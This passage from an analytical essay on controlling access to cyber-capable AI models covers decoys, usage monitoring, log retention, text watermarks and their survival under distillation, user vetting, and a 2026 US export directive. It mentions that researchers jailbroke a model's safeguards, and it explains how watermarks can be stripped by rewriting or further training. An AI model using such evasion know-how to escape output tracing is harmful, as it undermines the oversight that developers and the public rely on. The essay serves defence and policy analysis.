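Going from 20 items to 1,000 barely changes the result, and no number of decoys helps against an intruder who always knows which item is real. The April group reportedly had a contractor's access but still had to guess where Mythos was, so it had only partial knowledge. A recruited engineer at a partner has the correct address in her instructions, and malicious software on an engineer's laptop can capture it as she works. Juels and Rivest exclude that last case by assuming that the intruder does not stay inside the system, but espionage groups often do.

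Decoys can still catch a recruited employee who goes beyond her own job. If the service asks her for another team's vulnerability reports, she has to search files she doesn't know, some of which may be decoys. This works better if the partner keeps the decoys secret from its staff. Grafana found that secrecy causes more false alarms, since several employees set off tokens just by looking around before the company told staff about them. Juels and Rivest thought that even a 25% chance of an alarm might deter some attackers.

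Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that no major login platform has adopted honeywords in more than a decade. They blame unsolved problems with making convincing decoys, fitting them into existing systems and reliability. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) describes how decoys that resemble the real password are harder for a thief to rule out, but also more likely to cause false alarms when entered by somebody who has stolen nothing. A decoy model name that differs from the real one by a single digit would carry the same risk, because a legitimate user could type it by mistake. Otherwise a developer has an easier task than a login platform, because it chooses all the names itself.

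### Patterns of use

Someone who never touches a decoy may still use the model unusually. Summer Fowler, a faculty member at IANS, recommended logging that records "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why". Logs can record the account and the model automatically, but to learn why, someone has to compare the requests with the person's assigned work, which usually only the employer can do.

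Possible signs of misuse include an account appearing in two countries on the same day, sending far more requests than usual, becoming active at three in the morning, or asking about code that its organisation neither makes nor uses. All of these can be innocent, since staff travel and AI agents run overnight. Underhill recommends analysing behaviour across both users and vendors, which would cover the route that the April group reportedly took.

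A small programme makes such checks much more practical. Suppose an automatic check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts each day. On a public service with 10 million accounts, that means 10,000 daily false alarms, and investigators will ignore most of them. In a programme with 5,000 approved users, it means five, and the developer can phone the user about each one. When Glasswing had only its first members, Anthropic could have known what each was working on, but keeping track becomes harder with each expansion.

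A patient user is harder to find even in a small programme. Suppose an engineer sends 100 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 30, and a spy using her account adds x more. After n days the spy has added xn requests, while the ordinary variation in her total is about 30√n. If investigators act only when the excess is three times that variation, they need

xn = 3 × 30√n, or n = (90/x)² days

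A spy who adds 50 requests a day stands out after four days, while one who adds five a day stands out only after 324 days, having sent 1,620 extra requests. These figures are illustrative, and they favour investigators because they assume that the spy's normal use doesn't change for almost a year. A recruited engineer could also replace some of her own requests with the intelligence service's, which would leave her total unchanged.

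The subject of her requests can still expose her, but less easily if her company has a good reason to examine the same software. Sometimes the best clue comes after an attack. If the attack exploits a previously unknown flaw, the developer can search its logs, provided they still exist, for anyone who used the model to examine the affected code.

### Secret code in the logs

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, it required customers to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic then deleted them unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. Customers could not get zero data retention, even through other companies' cloud platforms. In the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter objected that an AI agent's traffic amounts to the entire codebase a person is working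 on.

Defenders have a serious objection to data retention. A power company's log might contain its control software and a list of the software's unpatched flaws, stored on computers the company doesn't control. A state might find that log more useful than the model. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic gave way to business customers less than three months after imposing the requirement. The Cyber Verification Program still generally requires retention.

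A thirty-day retention period is also short for catching spies. If an intelligence service waits six months to use a flaw, the conversation in which the model found it will probably have been deleted. The developer could keep a much smaller record for longer, listing only the account, time, model and name of the software examined. This would show who had examined a given program without storing any code, although partners might consider even that list sensitive.

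As compromises, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed automated checks without retention and logs kept in the customer's own cloud. These protect code from the developer and from anyone who breaks into the developer's systems. But if the recruited employee is one of the partner's administrators, she may be able to delete the evidence. To prevent this, the partner would have to store its logs where no single employee could change them.

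### Marks in the model's answers

A developer can also mark its model's text. Claude models released since August 2026 do this with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't see. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company introduced it to comply with the EU's AI Act. When several next words would serve equally well, a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark, that number is calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether a text fits them.

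Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, set out the mathematics of a closely related method. The key gives each candidate word v a number R_v between 0 and 1. If the model assigns the word a probability p_v, it picks the word with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Averaged over all possible numbers, each word still appears as often as it would without the watermark.

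To test a text, the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for its words. In unmarked text, each word contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, a choice between two equally likely words contributes 1.5 on average. After 25 such choices, the expected total is 37.5 for marked text and 25 for unmarked text, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations of the unmarked total. After 400 choices, the expected totals are 600 and 400, a difference of ten standard deviations.

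When the model has only one word it can write next, the watermarking key can't affect the choice, so that word carries no mark. Anthropic therefore expects less watermarking in computer code, where the mark appears mainly in places such as comments. Completely rewriting any text removes the mark. Watermarking is therefore a poor way to trace a stolen vulnerability, because a spy can describe it in her own words.

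Claude's watermark also cannot identify a leaking partner, because it contains no information about the user or organisation. The developer could instead give each partner its own key and test a leaked text against every key. With 200 keys and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each, a text generated with none of the keys would match at least one of them 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). To keep the overall rate near 1%, each test would need a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, which requires a longer text.

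Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reports that most people still can't test for the watermark because AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. This secrecy makes accusations harder for outsiders to verify, but a copier with unrestricted access to a detector could keep rewriting a text until the watermark disappeared.

### Whether marks survive training

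Someone who copies a model by training a student model on its watermarked answers may pass on the watermark without knowing it. In the *TextSeal* experiment, researchers at Meta had a teacher with 14 billion parameters solve 5,000 maths problems, then trained a student with 3 billion parameters on the solutions that passed their quality checks. All three watermarks tested transferred to the student. For TextSeal, the student was trained on 2,352 solutions, and the probability of such a strong signal arising by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermark did not significantly change how much the student learned. But detecting it required the student's weights and its training texts, which a copier would not hand over.

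*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the suspect model's answers, to 1,900 questions in the experiments. The test feeds these answers to a small unmarked model and calculates which weight changes would make that model more likely to produce them. It does the same with answers from the teacher (the model that may have been copied), marked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, then removes the changes that unmarked models' answers also produce. If the suspect's remaining changes match those for the real key better than those for any decoy, that is evidence of copying. A model that had not copied the teacher would produce this result once in 1,000 tests.

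A detection test that needs only a model's answers was tried on 1,200 student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, with 24 different designs. The test caught 79% of them when the watermark used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. An older test that also needs only the answers caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively, at the same false-alarm rate.

A careful copier could exploit the test's weaknesses. In the harder setting, with three preceding tokens, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the mark, and caught over 90% once the share reached 75%. It also depends on the questions matching the subject the student was trained on. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it identified 83% of students trained on maths when it used similar maths problems, but only 4% when it used programming tasks. Further reinforcement learning did not hide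 the mark, but after further training on ordinary reasoning examples, the test flagged only 3% of students, even with a 5% false-alarm rate. A tester with full access to the weights could still find the mark.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a watermark can pass to a student model through scores alone. This matters because Chinese companies reportedly used Claude to grade answers. The watermark was still detectable after further training, but targeted removal weakened it. Older methods often had to make answers much worse to leave a strong mark, so Xu, Robey and colleagues, in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), choose words that a student is especially likely to learn from. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a watermark that fully resists training as an open problem.

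These tests could help to identify a company that copied a restricted model and published the result. They would not work on a copy that an intelligence service kept on its own computers, because outsiders could not query it. Any evidence would come after the copying, so it might support sanctions or a lawsuit but would not help remove the intruder sooner.

### When an alarm sounds

Juels and Rivest list responses ranging from a silent message to an administrator to shutting down the whole system until everyone has a new password. Closing the account ends that access immediately but also alerts the intruder. A state with a second way in will then use it more carefully. If the developer watches for a while instead, it may learn who is behind the account and which other accounts they control, but they can keep using the model in the meantime.

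Juels and Rivest also suggest letting the login proceed on a decoy system. A developer could similarly send the suspect account's requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 already does with sensitive requests. A capable intruder would probably notice the worse answers before long. If the alarm were false, an honest defender would lose a few days of good results.

The developer also has to call the partner, preferably someone outside the team that uses the model, since the team's own contact could be the recruited employee. It should not suspend a whole organisation over one alarm, because an adversary could set off decoys to cut a hospital off from the model. For this reason, Juels and Rivest recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence.

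Once the account is closed, the developer can list every flaw revealed in the intruder's saved answers and ask the software makers to repair those first. If nobody kept the answers, it can only guess which flaws the intruder knows about. Grafana made its stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but software flaws take longer to fix. At the average repair time of 63 days, a spy removed after two days could still exploit a flaw for about two months, and for longer against anyone slow to install the update.

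## Vetting individual users and excluding people by nationality

Alarms and logs can only shorten the time a spy has access. The developer would never have approved the electricity company's engineer if it had known that she worked for a foreign intelligence service. Personnel-level vetting tries to uncover such ties by checking and authorising each user, rather than the organisation that employs them. In June 2026 the US government tried a much cruder filter and barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models.

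### What a check on a person can find

Checking identity documents keeps out strangers with false names and makes it harder for a banned user to come back under another account. Checking with the employer confirms that the person works there and has a reason to use the model. An engineer recruited by a foreign state passes both checks.

Background investigators look for reasons a person might betray their employer's trust, such as debts, unexplained money, hidden foreign contacts or relatives whom a foreign state could threaten. Governments use questionnaires, official records and interviews with people who know the applicant, and the process can take months. A private company can buy searches of credit and criminal records in some countries, but it can't see intelligence files.

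These checks assess a person at one point in time, and an intelligence service can recruit her the next day, so continuous review repeats them. Suppose each repeat has a 60% chance of exposing a recruited agent. With repeats every five years, an agent goes undetected for 5.8 years on average, which is 2.5 years until the first repeat plus another 3.3 because some repeats miss her. With yearly repeats, the average is 14 months.

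Two further measures limit the damage if vetting fails. Under least access, each person gets only the models, permissions and code that the job needs, and loses them when the job ends. Under a two-person rule, a colleague must approve certain actions. Even a colleague with a 10% chance of noticing something odd about a request has an 88% chance of noticing it in at least one of 20 such requests. But AI agents can send thousands of requests a day, so the rule is practical only for rare and dangerous steps, such as producing a working exploit or examining software that the company neither makes nor uses.

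### What the developers require of individuals

OpenAI checks people who join its programme on their own more closely than people who join through an employer. For individuals, it uses Persona to link a real person to the account before granting access, according to Biometric Update, and a hardware-backed passkey protects later logins. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* tells individuals to check both before contacting support. Under OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, an organisation can instead attest that its own login system resists phishing.

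Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns customers that, under the requirements, they can no longer fully automate work that relies on API keys. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, so access depends on location as well as identity.

Anthropic has a similar split. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* tells an organisation's employees not to apply separately, whereas independent researchers apply in their own names. Independent researchers, who can get only Defense Access, therefore have to show Anthropic a document that members of a company's attack-testing team may not have to show.

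This makes some sense, because an employer has interviewed its staff, sees them at work and can be held to a contract. However, an intelligence service would rather recruit someone with wide permissions at a well-known company than a freelancer with few. Neither developer appears to investigate the backgrounds of its customers' employees itself.

### Five agents among 10,000 users

Suppose a programme has 10,000 users, and five of them work for foreign intelligence services. The developer introduces a check that catches 60% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it flags 3 agents and 100 innocent people (1% of 9,995), so about one flagged person in 34 is an agent. If the five agents' results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

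1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The check would need to catch 87% of agents to have an even chance of keeping out all five. Additional checks help if they look for different things. The table assumes that each additional check works as well as the first and that the checks' mistakes are unrelated.

| Number of checks | Agents flagged, on average | Others wrongly flagged | Chance that at least one agent gets through |
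|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 100 | 92% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 199 | 58% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 297 | 28% |

In practice the mistakes are related, because a spy with a clean record and no debts is likely to pass every check of records and debts. The developer also has to decide what to do with the people it flags. Excluding them all would shut out a hundred defenders for every three spies, while investigating them first would require staff who can distinguish defenders from spies.

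In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for lie-detector tests, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 innocent people. If they set it to fail only 38 innocent people, it would miss eight of the spies.

The value of a 60% check depends on its purpose. Cutting the number of agents from five to two leaves fewer people who can pass on vulnerability reports, and some services may lose their only source. But a service whose agent gets through still has access to the model. Admitting fewer people would help more. If the programme needed only 1,000 of the 10,000 users, and agents were no more likely than other users to be chosen, the chance that at least one got past the single check would fall to 18%. The true figure would be higher, because real agents would try to be among the thousand.

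### Cleared insiders and false employees

Governments have much more experience vetting people than AI developers do, but their investigators have failed in several ways. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became its leading analyst on Cuba, and the FBI arrested her only in 2001. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had held a security clearance for years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union. He passed two lie-detector tests while spying, and lived far beyond his salary until his arrest in 1994.

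Other people with clearances have leaked secrets without working for a foreign service. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for system administrators. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents on Discord for months before his arrest in 2023. His superiors had warned him more than once about looking at intelligence unrelated to his job.

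Clearances work better than these cases may suggest. About four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, and few of them are known to have spied. Nobody knows how many would-be spies were turned away by investigators or never applied because they expected questions. But the cases show that vetting works badly on its own. Teixeira's superiors had the useful evidence in his case, which was what he was reading.

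The files that vetting produces are also valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records covering 21.5 million people. If a developer recorded the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of everyone approved to use Mythos, spies who stole those records could use them to decide whom to recruit and how to approach them. The developer would do better to keep only the result of each check and leave the evidence with a separate body.

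North Korea has used a different method, placing workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired one as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing because he was using a real American's identity. The company detected him when his new laptop began loading malware, and cut off the laptop within about half an hour.

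Christina Chapman kept company laptops running at her home in Arizona so that workers overseas appeared to be in the United States. The scheme got them jobs at more than 300 American companies, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Requiring a registered device did not stop the fraud, because the company laptops really were in Arizona. Live selfies and hardware keys make such fraud harder, but a paid helper can hold a key. Programmes that rely on employers to know their staff can therefore give access to impostors those employers have hired.

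### The directive of 12 June

Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving such people access to either model. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, noted that he threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

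The reported cause was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had used to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor. It later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models, including one from China's Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Semafor's source gave suspected Chinese access to Mythos as a further reason.

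The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A customer's account shows a payment method and perhaps a country, neither of which establishes citizenship. Ten days after the directive, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some consumers for government identification. Even that would often not have established nationality, since a driving licence doesn't normally state it.

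Business customers posed a harder problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, points out that people also reach a model indirectly, through sales tools, programming software and automated agents that send it requests. To comply, a company would have had to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work might set off such a request. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, remarks in passing that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. The practical difficulty was real, but both explanations could be true.

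The order named only the two newer models, and Bloomberg found that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, the April model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, according to Techzine. They included Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned in the week of the directive that access was no longer possible. Anthropic did not explain how it had decided that some American companies would keep access and an allied public agency would not receive it.

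### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on export controls, which govern what goods and technology American companies may send abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats that as a shipment to the person's home country.

Typing a question to a model on an American server probably does not count as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if they already applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to respond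 that a foreign user can extract a model's abilities from its answers through distillation. The essay calls this argument weak, because the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though someone could, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible case. The rules define technology broadly enough that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, although this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards were failing. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

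### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained unavailable. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified to use Mythos 5, including many of America's largest firms, according to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

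The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. After two weeks, the government had therefore returned to a system of approving organisations and trusting them to know their staff. The main change from April was that the government now had a say in which organisations were on the list. An Indian engineer at an approved bank in New York could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unapproved bank could not.

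Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the decision was based on a review of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

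Anthropic described what it had done and promised in more detail:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests.
- For models that advance dangerous capabilities, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own staff to help them test.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
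- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.

None of these commitments concerns the nationality of users. The government had restricted who could use the models, and it lifted that restriction in return for better control over what the models do. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the politics of the reversal were still unclear, including how much the alleged link to China had mattered. If a Chinese group really had a working login, a better filter for ordinary Fable customers would not have ended that access.

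### Nationality as a proxy for risk

There are reasons to treat nationality as evidence of risk. A state can threaten a user's relatives who live under its control, and some states can legally compel their citizens to help their intelligence services. Someone abroad is also harder to prosecute. The American security clearance system generally admits only citizens, but it also investigates them.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 users are foreign nationals, and that three of the five agents are among them. A foreigner is then six times as likely as a citizen to be an agent (0.15% against 0.025%), but 99.85% of the foreigners are honest. Banning foreign nationals would remove three agents and 1,997 honest users. The 60% check also removed three agents, but wrongly flagged only about 100 honest users.

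The ban would also leave the other two agents in place, and the intelligence services that lost agents would try to recruit citizens instead. Montes, Ames, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans, and the North Korean workers claimed to be American. The ban would, however, exclude every honest user of a banned nationality, because honest users state their nationality truthfully.

The June directive's scope fits oddly with one of its two legal grounds, which concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review notes that the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. Permanent residents do not count as foreign under these rules, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept access while a British government scientist lost it. The wider ban could be defended as a way to stop a Chinese officer from gaining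 access by posing as a Canadian, but he could pose as an American just as well.

Rozenshtein points out that the order could also have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He argues that, in the longer run, such rules would make it hard for American laboratories to hire the foreign experts on whom their lead depends.

Nationality is more useful as one reason for closer review than as grounds for excluding everyone with the same passport. A reviewer could ask more questions of an applicant whose family lives in a country with a hostile intelligence service, and could limit what that person may do alone. This takes longer and requires investigators who know how such services pressure people.

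### The executive order on covered models

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on a voluntary role for the government. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

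Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials with access must follow rules on confidentiality and insider risk, which is sensible given the government's own record. Developers and officials are to choose the trusted partners together. The order also calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. It expressly creates no power to require a licence.

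The Commerce Department then required one under a different law. On the day it eased the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave officials the names of its first partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step. But after seeing a competitor suddenly lose its main product, a developer may not feel entirely free to refuse a government request.

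### Who should decide

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that the state shut down, argued days before the directive that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point on the day of the shutdown and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI went further in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, calling the release of Mythos to a vetted set of American organisations "the right model".

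The best argument for such a gate against state-sponsored adversaries is that a government has information a developer lacks. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant meets a foreign officer every month, or that hackers are inside a partner's network. Anthropic can't learn either of these things from a passport and a company registration number. A government also answers to voters and courts, at least in principle, while a developer loses money when it turns away a paying customer.

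The June case counts against this approach. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, complained that officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch and then disabled it with a tool designed for foreign adversaries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented. It also noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Secret letters to single companies invite that suspicion, justified or not, because outsiders have no way to check it.

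IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports objections from politicians in two allied countries. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a dependent country could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British researchers and companies had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off.

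In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two specialists at the University of Surrey, draw a close parallel between access to frontier models and satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility alone led Europe to build its own system, Galileo. They doubt that most countries could do the same with frontier models, because training one costs too much. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, with open-weight models as a fallback.

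The fallback is much weaker for now. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American test in July in which Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested without their outer safeguards, completed it six or seven times. An ally that loses access to the closed models therefore loses defensive ability and may turn to a Chinese product instead. Excluding allies works against a restriction if its purpose is to protect the United States "and its allies", as Anthropic put it in April.

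Others object to letting the companies choose who gets access. When Anthropic picked the first Glasswing members, it decided which banks and software makers could repair their flaws first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what someone who is refused access can do about it. A place on a list of trusted partners is also worth money, so a developer has a reason to favour good customers. Reddie describes the companies as de facto gatekeepers, whom governments expect to protect national security while they compete for sales. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out.

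RUSI does not think that letting Washington decide would solve this, because the American threshold is classified. It contrasts the executive order with the EU's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to a model under published legal powers. It also warns that a government can push a developer negotiating alone into terms that an industry-wide standard would help the developer resist. *Fable's Return and Fallout* is more sceptical of any government intervention, because officials might approve only a few companies' models, but it also asks for a predictable process if governments do intervene.

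Much of this dispute comes from treating access as one decision. Security agencies are best placed to judge whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. Developers can see what an account is doing and close it within minutes. Neither is well placed to decide whether a Polish hospital or an American bank should get help first, which is a political choice and needs public criteria. Even the security clearance system, which has to protect secret evidence, generally gives rejected applicants written reasons and a chance to appeal. The executive order has no such procedure for organisations or users left off a list.
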